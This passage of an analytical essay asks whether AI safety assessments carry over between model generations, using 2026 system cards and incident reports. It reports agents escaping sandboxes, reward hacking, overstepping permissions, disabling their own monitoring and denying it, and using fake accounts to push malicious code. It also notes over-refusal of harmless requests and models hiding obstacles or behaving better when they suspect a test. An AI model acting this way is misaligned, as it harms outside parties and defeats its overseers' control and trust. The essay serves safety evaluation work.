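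Introducing a new design gradually lowers the chance that a flaw will cause another crash before the fleet is grounded, even though it doesn't make any single flight safer. Suppose a design flaw causes one crash per 300,000 flights, and 350 airplanes with this flaw each make four flights a day. After the first crash, investigators need 132 days to persuade regulators to ground the fleet, the time between the two MAX crashes. The chance of at least one more crash before the grounding is about 46%. With 35 airplanes, it is about 6%.

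A slow introduction still exposes the first users to a risk that nobody can measure well. Littlewood and Strigini suggest that regulators could openly set less demanding requirements for some systems early in their service lives. They would then have to defend the decision as a judgment about acceptable risk, without overstating the evidence.

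## What changes between AI model generations, and what do developers carry forward?

AI developers, like aviation regulators, have to decide how much of an old safety assessment still applies to a new design, but they have to do it far more often. OpenAI published safety reports on seven launches between July 9 and November 17, 2026, about one every three weeks. A launch can differ from the previous one in what the model can do, how the developer trained it, and how people use it, and each of these changes can make a different part of the earlier safety work out of date.

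### How the task changes

A more capable model can create risks that earlier safeguards didn't have to address. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026) describes the company's first model to reach the "Critical" level for cybersecurity, one above "High", in its Preparedness Framework, the rules OpenAI sets itself for dangerous capabilities. With the right tools, GPT-6 Astra can find unknown flaws in many well-protected systems and exploit them without a person guiding each step. The framework requires safeguards for a Critical model even when it is used only inside the company. OpenAI therefore encrypted its copies of the model, monitored all of the model's tool use, and required it to pass alignment tests before internal use.

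New training can change what an old test measures. GPT-6 Astra refused to answer much of a 60-question test of hands-on biology knowledge and scored 63%, below the expert baseline of 80%. When OpenAI counted refusals as correct answers, as a precaution, the score rose to 90%. A developer that looked only at the first score might have concluded that the model knew less than experts, when the refusals may have been the reason for the low score.

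How people use a model can change even if the model stays the same. On September 29 OpenAI launched Dots, personal agents that ran on GPT-6 Astra, a model it had released less than four weeks earlier. TechSpot's *OpenAI takes on Meta Muse with always-on Dots agents* (2026) reports that OpenAI had delayed a newer model, GPT-6.1 Astra, over safety concerns less than a day before the launch. Forlini (2026), in *OpenAI ramps up fight with Meta Muse*, says Dots can browse the web, send email and make purchases, depending on which accounts the user connects. Each has its own cloud computer and can work on a task for a long time. An agent with access to a user's accounts can send email or money itself, so its mistakes can do harm without anyone acting on them, unlike a chatbot's bad advice.

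OpenAI reran many of its GPT-6 Astra tests on Dots and added new ones. In each of 100 trials, it sent a Dot 500 simulated emails, 166 of which tried to make it reveal private information, forward mail or divert payments. None of the attacks succeeded, which is a good result, but with only 100 trials, the true failure rate could still be as high as about 3% of trials.

Another new test gave a Dot a series of related tasks and changed its permissions along the way. The Dot exceeded its permissions in 8.6% of trials with five tasks between the first and the last, and in 19.7% of trials with ten. The consequences were limited in every case, but a test with only one task would not have shown this increase.

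The assessment of a product like Dots can also go out of date after launch, because the developer may change the model behind it or make it available to more people. Forlini reports that OpenAI began sending some Dots tasks to cheaper models in November, starting with GPT-6.1 Terra, and in December lowered the subscription needed to use Dots from $100 a month to $20.

### Small steps and large ones

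OpenAI's seven launches differed greatly in how much they changed:

| Date in 2026 | Launch | Main change |
|---|---|---|
| July 9 | GPT-5.6 Sol, Terra and Luna | Sol clearly better than GPT-5.5 |
| September 3 | GPT-6 Astra | First OpenAI model at Critical for cybersecurity |
| September 22 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna | Cheaper models, still at High |
| September 29 | Dots | New product on an existing model |
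| October 7 | GPT-6 Sol and Luna update | Revised versions of two existing models |
| October 26 | GPT-6.1 Terra | Another model in the GPT-6 family |
| November 17 | GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol | Astra reaches High for AI self-improvement, Sol reaches Critical for cybersecurity |

Anthropic's releases are similarly uneven. The April *System Card* (2026) for Claude Mythos Preview reported "a striking leap in scores" on many benchmarks. Seven weeks later, the *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 4.8 concluded that the model did not advance the capability frontier.

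Version numbers are a poor guide to the size of these steps. GPT-5.6 Sol's version number was only 0.1 higher than GPT-5.5's, but OpenAI called the model "a step function better", and *GPT-5.6*, a review of its system card, agrees. Claude Sonnet 5 got a new whole number, but Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for the model says it was behind the company's larger models. Names can also change meaning. Sol was the best model in the GPT-5.6 family, but the cheaper alternative to Astra in the GPT-6 family. GPT-6 Sol did not reach Critical for cybersecurity in September. GPT-6.2 Sol reached it eight weeks later, according to the system card quoted in *GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (Mowshowitz, 2026).

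A capability index is a better measure. The best known is the Epoch Capabilities Index, from the research group Epoch AI, and both Anthropic and OpenAI keep internal versions of it. It combines many benchmarks by assuming that a model's score depends on the gap between its capability, C, and the benchmark's difficulty, D:

score = 1 / (1 + e^(−α(C − D)))

The value α is how sharply the benchmark separates strong models from weak ones. The formula explains why a single benchmark can make a large step look small. Suppose α is 1 and a new model's capability rises by one unit:

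| Benchmark | Old model | New model |
|---|---|---|
| Too easy | 98.2% | 99.3% |
| About right | 38% | 62% |
| Too hard | 0.7% | 1.8% |

The improvement is the same in every row, but only the middle benchmark shows it clearly. The index combines many benchmarks in one fit, so it can keep measuring progress after the older ones become too easy.

An index still reduces a model to one number, and a launch can change some abilities much more than others. These are OpenAI's results for three of its models:

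| Test | GPT-5.6 Sol | GPT-6 Sol | GPT-6 Astra |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sandbox Bench (hacking), targets beaten out of 22 | 1 | 1 | 10 |
| SEC-Bench Pro (finding flaws in software that runs web code) | 79.1% | 66.3% | 85.4% |
| HealthBench Professional (clinical questions) | 60.5 | 60.8 | 64.7 |
| Predicting how well variants of a virus shell package DNA (correlation) | 0.529 | 0.534 | 0.528 |

GPT-6 Astra did much better than GPT-5.6 Sol on Sandbox Bench but no better on the virus test, and an average would hide both results. For safety work, it was a new generation in hacking but perhaps not in this kind of biology, so old biology assessments probably remained more useful than old cybersecurity ones. GPT-6 Sol, despite its number, was roughly level with its predecessor on most of these tests and worse on one.

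### What passes from one launch to the next

Developers reuse much of what they built for earlier launches, but each kind of asset can stop working for its own reasons:

| Asset | Example | What can make it less useful |
|---|---|---|
| Test suites | OpenAI's biology, hacking and workplace tests | The model gets nearly everything right or has seen the answers |
| Attack examples | Prompts that defeated earlier GPT models | Attackers find new methods |
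| Safety classifiers | Filters that block dangerous biology and hacking requests | Harmful requests take an unfamiliar form |
| Training methods | Practice against an automated attacker | The same training produces different behavior in a new model |
| Monitoring tools | A system that reviews an agent's reasoning and actions | The model's written reasoning reveals less |
| Incident procedures | Rules for alerting staff and stopping work | The next incident happens somewhere they don't cover |
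| Written policies | Rules on when an agent must ask for approval | A new product makes new actions possible |

Test suites are the easiest asset to see in the published reports. OpenAI's *Addendum to GPT-6 Astra System Card* (2026), which covers GPT-6.1 Terra, uses largely the same test headings as the original. OpenAI also added a test called Blocker Deception, which was not in the September report but appears in the October update, *GPT-6 Sol and GPT-6 Luna* (2026), and in November's *GPT-6.2 System Card* (2026).

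Developers also replace some tests between generations. For GPT-6 Astra, OpenAI dropped two older tests of prompt injection, an attack that hides instructions in material the model reads, because recent models passed them too easily. It also retired two of its three tests of advanced biological design and added three new ones. In one of the retired tests, the model had to identify which of five proteins would bind to a target, without being told that only one would. Some early versions of the model worked this out from a variable name in the test software that included "single_true".

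Results from a revised test can't be compared directly with results from the old version. OpenAI updated its alignment tests between the launches of GPT-6 Astra and GPT-6 Sol. On one of them, GPT-5.6 Sol tried to get around a safety reviewer in 5% of trials before the update and 7.3% after it. Someone who compared a new model's result on the revised test with the old 5% could mistake a change in the test for a change in the model. OpenAI avoided this by doing the extra work of running its older models on the revised tests too.

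Testing a new model with old jailbreaks, which are prompts designed to get around a model's safety training, can exaggerate progress. Suppose 10% of all jailbreaks work on each of two models, but not always the same ones. A tester collects 1,000 that worked on the old model and tries them on the new one. The new model resists about 900 and the old model resists none, although both are equally safe. OpenAI's fixed set of jailbreaks has this bias because attacker models wrote the prompts to defeat past GPT models, and OpenAI says the older models' low scores are expected. The prompts are still useful for checking that old weaknesses haven't returned. To look for new ones, OpenAI also uses attackers that adapt to the new model's responses.

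Software around the model generally carries over more easily than behavior trained into it. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Fable 5.1 and Claude Mythos 5.1 covers a single model released in two forms, of which Fable 5.1 has extra safeguards against dangerous biology and hacking work. A developer can keep safeguards of this kind and replace the model behind them. For GPT-6 Sol and Luna, OpenAI used the same safeguards it had described in its *GPT-5.6 System Card* (2026). Its *Update to GPT-5 System Card* (December 2025) describes the company's approach to GPT-5.2 as "largely the same" as for the two previous versions.

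Developers have to recheck trained behavior in each new model generation. SecureBio, a biosecurity group, tested an early version of GPT-6.2 Astra with OpenAI's separate biology filters turned off. According to its *GPT-6.2 Astra Pre-Release Testing Report* (2026), the model rarely refused requests for help with evading biosecurity screening, although GPT-6 Astra had refused them under similar conditions. After SecureBio reported this, OpenAI supplied an updated version that refused every request. The versions with all production safeguards had refused throughout. The refusals OpenAI had trained into the earlier model did not carry over to the early version of the new one, but the filters still worked and an old test revealed the problem.

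OpenAI has extended its monitoring tools to new uses. It first monitored its employees' work with Codex, its coding agent, and later all internal use of GPT-6 Astra with tools. According to OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026), its monitoring of outside customers' use parallels this internal setup. OpenAI then adapted it for Dots. These monitors depend partly on the reasoning a model writes before it acts, so they can become less reliable if newer models reveal less in that reasoning, as GPT-6 Astra did.

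Developers can also turn an incident into a test. Earlier OpenAI models had misbehaved seriously while attempting very hard hacking exercises, in what the company calls the Hugging Face incident. OpenAI tightened its controls on training and testing, then built a test in which a model faces similar exercises and could cheat by attacking a nearby, off-limits system. By November, OpenAI's *Managing frontier AI risk*, an outline of its safeguards from research to release, had a section on incident response and disclosure.

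Written policies often need editing when a product changes. OpenAI's confirmation policy specifies when an agent should stop and ask the user, for example before some purchases. OpenAI had a version for Codex but wrote another for Dots because they act on their own initiative, then revised it after testers found weaknesses. The *ChatGPT agent System Card* from July 2025 describes a similar approach, in which OpenAI extended the controls from an earlier browsing agent and added safeguards for new risks, such as those from the ability to run code.

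### Testing new models on old conversations

OpenAI also tests new models on saved conversations from earlier ones. One set of tests uses real ChatGPT conversations that were difficult for earlier models. Another uses conversations in which users reported a factual error, and checks whether the new model repeats it.

The most elaborate version replays OpenAI employees' past work with Codex:

1. OpenAI selects tasks that involved at least one tool and whose conversation and files it can reconstruct.
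2. It keeps everything up to the final turn, then has the old model and the new one each produce that turn again.
3. Another model simulates the tools' responses, sometimes by running code in a copy of the original workspace.
4. A monitor rates any misbehavior from 0 to 4. Level 3 covers actions that a reasonable user would strongly object to, such as deleting stored data without asking.

This can reveal rare problems before a launch. Across 54,218 tasks, the monitor flagged 34 of GPT-6 Astra's turns at level 3 or above, compared with 73 for GPT-5.6 Sol, a reduction of 53% (95% range roughly 30% to 69%). A test of 500 tasks would have produced, on average, less than one such flag per model, too few to compare them.

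The simulation is fairly realistic. OpenAI showed a judge model the original and replayed versions of a task and asked which was real. The judge picked GPT-6 Astra's replay as the real one 42.6% of the time, where 50% would mean it couldn't tell them apart. But evaluation awareness appeared in GPT-6 Astra's reasoning in 9.6% of the replayed tasks, compared with 0.76% in the original traffic, so the new model may have behaved better in some replays than in real work. The improvement remained after excluding tasks where either model showed this awareness, though such awareness can also be present without appearing in a model's written reasoning.

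A more basic problem is that old conversations contain only what people asked old models to do. If a fraction u of requests to the new model are of a new kind, the rate of serious misbehavior in real use is

real rate = (1 − u) × rate on familiar tasks + u × rate on new tasks

Suppose the old model misbehaved on 0.13% of requests and the new model misbehaves on 0.06% of familiar ones. If 5% of requests involve new tasks and the new model misbehaves on 1% of those, its overall rate is about 0.11%. The replay would show misbehavior falling by more than half, when it had fallen by less than a fifth. Replaying ten times as many old conversations wouldn't help, because none of them contain the new tasks. Ariane 5's engineers would have had the same problem if they had tested the real software only on Ariane 4's trajectory.

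When a model improves, people are likely to ask for new things because they start giving it work that the old one couldn't do. A new product changes requests even faster. A collection of Codex tasks is little help in predicting how an agent will behave when it shops, answers email and manages a calendar for weeks. OpenAI similarly cautions that its replay of internal work is only an additional signal and doesn't directly measure safety among outside users.

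Replaying only the last turn also misses any mistakes the new model would have made earlier in the task, because an older model and the user's reactions to it shaped the preceding turns. This matters more for long tasks, where small departures from the user's instructions can accumulate.

A gradual launch can supply some of the missing data. OpenAI says it spent about two months refining Dots with its $100-a-month subscribers before offering Dots to others. It had also saved employees' sessions with Dots and edited some to create situations that hadn't occurred, for instance by removing the sentence in which a user had approved an action. It then checked whether its automatic reviewer would block that action. Edited sessions can cover dangers that haven't come up yet, but only those that someone at OpenAI thinks of.

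### When can a developer reuse an old assessment?

Running every test on every small release would be slow and expensive, so developers rely on some earlier assessments. They usually argue that the new model is no more capable than one they have already assessed. OpenAI skipped its tests for Critical biological capability on GPT-6 Luna because Luna scored below GPT-5.6 Sol on all the tests for the High level. Anthropic's *System Card* (2026) for Claude Opus 5 similarly compares the model with Claude Fable 5, which Anthropic had judged to pose very low alignment risk, and finds Opus 5 no more capable overall.

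This argument is reasonable for dangers that require ability, since a model that can't design a virus won't help anyone do it. But it holds only if the tests measure ability. OpenAI notes that some of Luna's better safety scores may reflect a general tendency to refuse, and refusals can also make a model look less capable unless the developer corrects for them.

The argument for reusing earlier assessments is weaker for a model's tendencies than for its capabilities. Claude Sonnet 5 did not advance Anthropic's capability frontier, but Anthropic rated its alignment risk as very low, but higher than for previous Sonnet models. A less capable model can still be less trustworthy, so a developer needs new alignment tests even when it can reuse a capability assessment.

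Developers' safety frameworks set out when a new assessment is due. The April 2025 version of OpenAI's Preparedness Framework covers every new frontier model the company releases, as well as smaller updates that turn out to be unexpectedly capable. It also covers significant changes in how people can use an existing model if the old reports no longer reasonably apply, which is the relevant trigger for a product like Dots.

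Some early frameworks set numerical thresholds for when to reassess models. Anthropic's October 2024 policy called for a full assessment once a model had four times the "effective compute" (computing power adjusted for better algorithms) of the last one assessed, or after six months of accumulated improvements in training and use. In its first framework, also from 2024, Google DeepMind aimed to assess models at every sixfold increase in effective compute and after every three months of such improvements.

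Comparing each model with a fixed starting point keeps a series of small releases from adding up to a large, unexamined increase in effective compute. If each release increases effective compute by 35%, a developer that compares each model only with the previous one would never reach the fourfold trigger, even though the fifth release has about 4.5 times the effective compute of the starting point. However, a compute trigger does not detect changes in use, so it would not have flagged Dots.

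Anthropic's rewritten policy of February 2026 relies more on judgment. The company publishes regular risk reports, and if it releases a model significantly more capable than those in the latest report, it has to explain how the new model affects the report's conclusions. This standard is more flexible than a numerical threshold, but outsiders will find it harder to check whether Anthropic has applied it consistently.

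The European Union has a more detailed rule in its Code of Practice for general-purpose AI, which OpenAI and Anthropic have signed. Under the July 2025 text, a developer may treat a model as "similarly safe or safer" than a reference model it has already assessed if:

- it foresees no materially different way for the new model to cause the harm in question;
- the new model scores no higher on relevant benchmarks, apart from minor increases that don't materially raise the risk; and
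- it knows of no difference in the model's design, tendencies, safeguards or access to tools that would be likely to raise the risk.

The comparison applies to one kind of risk at a time, so a model could qualify on biological weapons but not on hacking. A developer whose model qualifies still has to do its own assessment of the model, but doesn't have to arrange independent outside testing for that risk. An outside tester, SecureBio, reported the missing refusals in GPT-6.2 Astra, so a developer that applied this exemption too generously could miss similar problems.

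The Code also requires a developer to update its report on an existing model if there is reason to think the old safety case no longer holds. Possible reasons include further training, new tools, serious incidents and material changes in how people use the model. Dots would have to come under this rule, because GPT-6 Astra itself hadn't changed and would score about the same as before on a hacking or biology benchmark. A new assessment after such a launch therefore depends on the developer recognizing that access to a user's email and money changes the risk.

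## Do safety results get worse when a more capable AI model arrives?

Safety results usually don't get worse, judging by what Anthropic and OpenAI publish. A new model typically does worse than its predecessor on a few safety measures and better on more of them. These results are less reassuring than they look, because Claude Mythos 5 did about as well as Claude Opus 4.8 in its launch tests but tried to deceive a real software developer during a government test in July 2026. Newer models also suspect more often that they are being tested, which could make them look safer than they are.

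### What a reset would look like

If safety experience resets, a score on some safety test should get worse when a new generation arrives, then improve as the developer learns to train and safeguard models of that kind. Checking for this pattern requires at least three models: the last of the old generation, the first of the new one, and a later one from the new generation. All three need to take the same test under the same conditions, including the instructions, tools and safeguards.

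Without results from the older model, we can't tell whether a falling failure rate is a recovery from a reset or the latest part of a long improvement. We also need the later model to tell whether a bad score is temporary or a lasting effect of greater capability, as when a new airplane is simply harder to build.

Ability also complicates the comparison, since a model may avoid misbehaving only because it can't. Suppose an old model finds a way out of its test environment in 5% of trials and always takes it, while a new model finds one in 50% of trials and takes it in a fifth of those. The failure rate doubles from 5% to 10%, even though the new model is much less likely to escape when it can. This would look like a reset even if all of the developer's safety training had carried over.

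### Anthropic's sandbox tests

A sandbox is an isolated environment that limits which files, tools and networks an AI agent can reach. *Measuring and mitigating agent sandbox escape with Siren* (O'Rahilly and Kaviani, 2026) describes a test in which Anthropic deliberately weakens the sandbox, gives the model a routine task, and leaves something outside the sandbox that would help with the task. Nobody tells the model that it may leave. *Anthropic's Siren Test Catches Claude Slipping Out of Its Sandbox* (Faisal, 2026) reports that Anthropic ran six models through the same set of more than 1,700 scenarios, without its product safeguards.

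The Siren column below shows how often a model used outside material in a way that no reasonable reading of the task allowed. The last column comes from a separate test of more than 1,800 scenarios and counts any use of outside material, such as credentials or files. Pogorelec (2026) covered that test in *Claude Mythos 5.2 arrives with stronger bug hunting and less sandbox-breaking behavior* when Mythos 5.2 came out.

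| Model | Siren: unjustified use | Separate test: any use |
|---|---|---|
| Mythos 5 | 25.8% | 39% |
| Mythos 5.1 | 12.7% | – |
| Opus 5.5 | 0.6% to 1.6% | 3.3% |
| Sonnet 5.5 | 0.6% to 1.6% | 5.1% |
| Mythos 5.2 | 0.6% to 1.6% | 3.1% |

Anthropic's models clearly improved after Mythos 5. But both series start with Mythos 5, so they can't show whether it was worse than the model before it. If Opus 4.8 would have scored 5% on the separate test, Mythos 5 was a setback and the later models recovered from it. If Opus 4.8 would have scored 40%, the problem predated Mythos 5 and Anthropic eventually reduced it. Running the older models through the test would settle this. OpenAI ran its older models through its own alignment tests when it revised them.

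The newest models still reached outside in 21% to 32% of Siren scenarios, but they misused what was there in at most about 8% of those cases. They still notice the way out, so the improvement seems to be mostly in what they do with the opportunity. Opus 5.5 and Mythos 5.2 differ by about four scenarios out of 1,800, which chance could easily explain.

Siren also shows why the conditions have to stay the same. Some scenarios contain text that gives the model broad authority over its machine or tells it to search thoroughly. Faisal reports that removing this text cut the rate of reaching outside by 23 to 26 percentage points in five of the six models, while removing deadlines and warnings about cost changed it by at most six points. A developer that reworded its instructions between two launches could create or hide a reset without noticing.

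Anthropic has not fully established why the newer models did better, according to the Chinese news report *Anthropic 推出 Siren 蜜罐系统* (杨, 2026). Anthropic's researchers think training on respecting boundaries may have helped. If the training scenarios resembled the test scenarios, the models could have improved less in other situations than they did on the test.

Anthropic's simpler fix was to name the type of sandbox and list six rules about its boundaries, which made every model 68% to 96% less likely to reach outside it. Like OpenAI's biology filters, this protection came from outside the model and worked across generations.

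### Results at successive Claude launches

Claude Mythos Preview's safety scores improved despite its large jump in capability over Opus 4.6, which is not what we would expect if such jumps caused resets. *Overview*, part of an unofficial summary of the system card, says that the model beat all its predecessors on essentially every safety measure. Its rate of destructive actions was 0.8%, down from 25% two generations earlier.

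*Section 4a* of the same summary covers reward hacking, in which a model gets credit for a task by exploiting a flaw in the scoring instead of doing the work. In computer-use tasks with instructions not to reward hack, Mythos Preview did so 3.8% of the time, compared with 31.6% for Opus 4.6.

Anthropic nevertheless argued that the model posed more risk than earlier ones, because a more capable model can do more damage when it misbehaves. The rate of destructive actions fell about 31-fold, from 25% to 0.8%, so the average destructive action would have to become about 31 times as harmful to cancel the drop. That seems unlikely for deleted files, but it's conceivable for an agent that can break into other people's computers.

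Later launches were more mixed:

| Model | Compared with | Better | Worse |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sonnet 5 | Sonnet 4.6 | Most alignment measures, including resistance to misuse | Refused more harmless security requests, and harmful background instructions swayed it slightly more |
| Mythos 5.1 | Opus 5 | Less likely to ignore explicit limits or falsely report a task as finished | Slightly worse overall, and more willing to help with misuse |
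| Opus 5.5 | Opus 5 | Less likely to overstep limits or take actions that are hard to undo | Refused malicious requests at the lowest rate of the models in its agent tests |

Mythos 5.1 comes closest to meeting the standard for a reset. Anthropic gives each new model an automated behavioral audit, which puts it through thousands of simulated situations. Mythos 5.1 did slightly worse on this audit than Opus 5, a less capable model released five weeks earlier. Anthropic's *Introducing Claude Opus 5.5* (2026) reports that Opus 5.5, released three weeks after Mythos 5.1, achieved the best scores of any model so far.

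Three things count against calling this a reset. Anthropic sells Mythos and Opus as separate lines, and the newer model did better in each, with Mythos 5.1 beating Mythos 5 and Opus 5.5 beating Opus 5. Three weeks is also very little time to learn from one launch and retrain another model. Finally, Anthropic had broadened its alignment testing for Opus 5.5, adding longer tasks and scenarios modeled on real incidents, so the tests may have differed slightly.

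Anthropic reports that Sonnet 5 also did worse on alignment than the company's more capable recent models. This counts against the idea that capability in itself makes safety scores worse.

Mythos 5 shows the limits of broad tests. At launch, Anthropic judged its behavior roughly comparable to that of Opus 4.8, and it had the best result yet on one outside test of prompt injection. The bad sandbox results came from tests for a narrower kind of temptation. Anthropic has since shown how broad tests can miss such a problem by deliberately training a misaligned model. The model was more willing to escape sandboxes and attack infrastructure but could still look largely normal on broad safety tests, eSecurity Planet's *Anthropic Tightens Claude Security After Agents Access Live Systems* reports. An unchanged overall score for a new generation is therefore weak evidence that nothing important got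 worse.

### Invented facts and unreported obstacles at OpenAI

OpenAI's models provide a clearer example of a score getting worse on an unchanged test. OpenAI's *o3 and o4-mini System Card* (2025) compares o3 with the older o1 on PersonQA, a set of questions about people:

| Answer | o1 | o3 |
|---|---|---|
| Correct | 47% | 59% |
| Invented | 16% | 33% |
| Neither | 37% | 8% |

The last row is the remainder after the other two, presumably mostly questions that the model declined to answer. OpenAI attributed the results to o3 making more claims overall, and therefore more true ones and more false ones, which is consistent with the numbers. If o3 did as well as o1 on the questions o1 had answered, it got about 41% of the additional ones right and made up answers to the rest. On that reading, o3 had at least as much knowledge as o1 but was worse at declining questions it couldn't answer correctly.

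OpenAI's next major model seems to have done better. The *GPT-5 System Card* (2025) reports that the reasoning version of GPT-5 had a 65% lower rate of factual errors than o3. But that comparison used typical ChatGPT questions and gave the models web access, so it doesn't show that the PersonQA score returned to o1's level. The recovery is therefore only likely, although the earlier worsening does meet the standard.

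The same tendency can reappear in another developer's models. Anthropic found that Mythos 5.1 declined to answer factual questions less often than Mythos 5 and gave more correct answers and more incorrect ones. Its net score was slightly lower, but the difference was within the margin of error.

OpenAI's most recent launch is too new for anyone to see a recovery. OpenAI's *Introducing GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol* (November 2026) reports that the two models scored about the same as GPT-6 Astra on most alignment tests. They took fewer improper actions in simulated workplace tasks, but in two tests they more often failed to mention an obstacle that had blocked their work, such as a missing file. Extra instructions in Codex substantially reduce these omissions. Because the instructions also change the conditions of the comparison, a better score in Codex wouldn't mean that the model itself had recovered.

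### Which of the 2026 incidents were new in kind?

A new generation might also fail in ways that no earlier test covered. Several AI agents caused incidents outside their test environments in 2026, and the question is whether earlier models had done the same.

AI models had already broken into real systems before the summer's models arrived. On July 21 OpenAI disclosed that several of its models had escaped an isolated test environment and reached the working systems of Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models and data. Anthropic's *Investigating three real-world incidents in our cybersecurity evaluations* reports that this disclosure prompted the company to search its own records, where it found three cases in which a Claude model had gained unauthorized access to another organization's systems. In August Anthropic found a fourth case, from January, involving an early version of Opus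 4.6. All four happened in hacking exercises from one outside partner. The instructions described a simulation with no internet access, but a configuration mistake had connected Claude to the real internet.

These dates depend on when people looked as well as when models misbehaved. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) reports that the company first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and later about 481 million. The wider scan found the same four incidents and no others as serious. Nobody had searched this widely before July, so a count of incidents by month of discovery would show a sudden increase even if the models' behavior had never changed.

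The Mythos 5 incident in July involved more deception. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests advanced models, gave Mythos 5 a hacking exercise on a simulated network. The Institute deliberately left internet access on, and the safeguards Anthropic applies to its general releases were off. In nine of 43 runs, the model went beyond the exercise and affected real people and organizations, according to Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of the UK AISI cybertesting incident* (2026). It submitted malicious code to a real software project and used fake accounts to pressure the project's maintainer. The Institute says no harm resulted.

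Nine in 43 is 21%, with a 95% range of about 10% to 36%. Comparing this with four serious incidents in hundreds of millions of transcripts would be misleading, because in most of those transcripts the model had no chance to reach the internet. The two counts also cover different conduct, since the nine include any unsanctioned action that affected outsiders.

In the four earlier incidents, Anthropic found no attempt to conceal evidence, and in some cases Claude tried to stop the task. Mythos 5's fake accounts were more serious misconduct than anything in those four. OpenAI's *GPT-4 Technical Report* (2023) had already described a test in which the model, with some help from researchers, deceived a freelance worker by claiming to have a vision impairment. The July 2026 case seems new because the model deceived strangers on its own initiative as part of an attack.

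Agents also interfered with their own oversight. *OpenAI says its AI agents disabled their own monitoring* (ABC News, October 2026) reports two cases in which agents took routine instructions as permission to weaken OpenAI's safety monitoring. One agent then falsely denied it. OpenAI said this could be benign over-persistence but that it had no satisfying explanation. Anthropic had seen similar behavior in its internal use of Mythos 5.1, which in rare cases worked around safety classifiers or started helper agents with permission checks turned off. Anthropic judged that the model was trying to finish the user's task and had no goal of its own.

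This behavior resembles what Mythos Preview did earlier, during training, when it got around network restrictions to take shortcuts in its tasks. It attempted this in about 0.05% of training episodes. In both cases the model treated a restriction as an obstacle to finishing the job. Newer agents meet more important restrictions because people give them longer tasks and access to more systems.

The largest published collection of cases doesn't clearly link misbehavior to a new model generation either. OpenAI had published 19 cases of misbehaving agents by October 16, most of them from May or June, according to *OpenAI discloses four more rogue AI incidents* (Fortune, October 2026). Most therefore came before the launches of GPT-5.6 in July and GPT-6 Astra in September, although some of the agents could have been running on unreleased models. Later cases may also not have been published yet.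 The Australian government didn't hear until September that an OpenAI agent had breached a Medicare data portal in June, according to *Australia plots AI crackdown after OpenAI's Medicare breach* (Information Age, November 2026). Nobody outside OpenAI can turn the 19 cases into a rate without knowing how many tasks the agents did each month.

Anthropic rated the risk of catastrophic harm from misalignment as "low" with Mythos 5.1, up from "very low". It attributed the change to greater uncertainty after the incident disclosures.

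### How safety tests stop working

Developers often replace safety tests, partly because models start to pass nearly every scenario, so few series of results last long enough to show a reset. A test that models nearly always pass can also hide a setback as well as an improvement. Suppose the old model fails two of 200 scenarios. A new model that is twice as likely to fail will fail about four, a difference that chance alone could easily produce.

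Tests of dangerous abilities have the opposite problem when models score too high. Anthropic tests how well a model can run a simulated covert influence campaign. A version of Mythos 5.1 without the usual safety training scored in the range Anthropic associates with a higher risk level. Anthropic called the result inconclusive, partly because the test appeared to have reached its ceiling and partly because the targets were simulated people.

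Test answers also leak into training data. SWE-bench Verified, a set of real programming problems, was once among the best-known tests of coding ability. Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* (September 2026) explains that OpenAI said in February 2026 that the test had lost its value, because models had seen some of the problems in training and many of the checks OpenAI audited rejected correct solutions. A model's score can therefore be too high because it remembers answers, or too low because the checks are faulty.

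Developers can sometimes correct a test after finding leaked answers. When Anthropic found them in one of its tests of Opus 4.6, it removed them and reran the 11 affected problems. Anthropic reports that the model still got eight right, so the leaks may have accounted for its earlier correct answers on the other three.

SWE-bench Verified and the Opus 4.6 problems measured ability. When a safety test leaks, the model may also learn to recognize the test and behave well only during it.

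### When a model suspects a test

Evaluation awareness, a model's recognition that it is being tested, is probably the most serious problem for these comparisons because it has increased while scores have improved. Greater capability may cause both, since a more capable model is better at spotting details that don't look real.

Anthropic uses interpretability tools, which read a model's internal activity, to estimate how often this awareness affects a model's choices during the behavioral audit. *Anthropic should measure the effect of evaluation awareness* (cheema, 2026) reports that it did so in 32% of transcripts for Opus 5, 35% for Mythos 5.1, 36% for Opus 5.5 and 43% for Mythos 5.2. The UK AI Security Institute used a different measure, and reports in *How AI systems are becoming harder to monitor* (December 2026) that an early version of Mythos 5.2 considered the possibility that it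 was in an alignment evaluation in 96% of cases. The two results are compatible because a model can consider this possibility without changing what it does.

A simple formula shows how much this could distort a score:

measured rate = real rate × (1 − s)

Here s is the share of misbehavior that suspicion of a test prevents. In the sandbox test, misbehavior fell from 39% for Mythos 5 to 3.1% for Mythos 5.2. If suspicion had no effect on Mythos 5, and both models would behave equally badly when they didn't suspect a test, s would have to be about 92% for Mythos 5.2.

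The audit figure suggests a smaller effect. If s were 43%, the real rate for Mythos 5.2 would be about 5.4%, still far below 39%. But the audit and the sandbox test are different, and the most tempting scenarios may also look most like tests, so s could be much higher than 43% in those scenarios. Given the Institute's 96%, suspicion could explain the whole improvement, but the figure doesn't prove that it does.

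According to XenoSpectrum's *Anthropic's Claude Mythos 5 Used Fake Accounts to Push Malicious Code* (2026), Anthropic and the Institute both found that Mythos 5 was the most aggressive model they tested on the July incident. They disagree about whether newer models behaved better because of improved training or because they recognized the test. When the Institute replayed the scenario, newer Claude models attacked less often and more often said they were in a test.

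Suspecting that its surroundings are simulated can also make a model behave worse, because it may attack a target if it expects no one to get hurt. That might help explain the four earlier incidents, where the instructions described a simulation, but it explains the July incident less well. In *Investigating alignment failures in AISI's incident* (October 2026), the Institute reports that telling Mythos 5 that the target was a real, unrelated person did not make it attack less often.

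Cheema's main complaint is that Anthropic's system card for Mythos 5.2 reports how common evaluation awareness is but has little on whether it makes the model behave better or worse, or by how much. A developer could estimate this by running each scenario in two versions, one with obvious signs of a test and one with as few as possible, and comparing the model's behavior. Testing both an older and a newer model this way would also show whether the apparent improvement between generations shrinks as the test gets more realistic.

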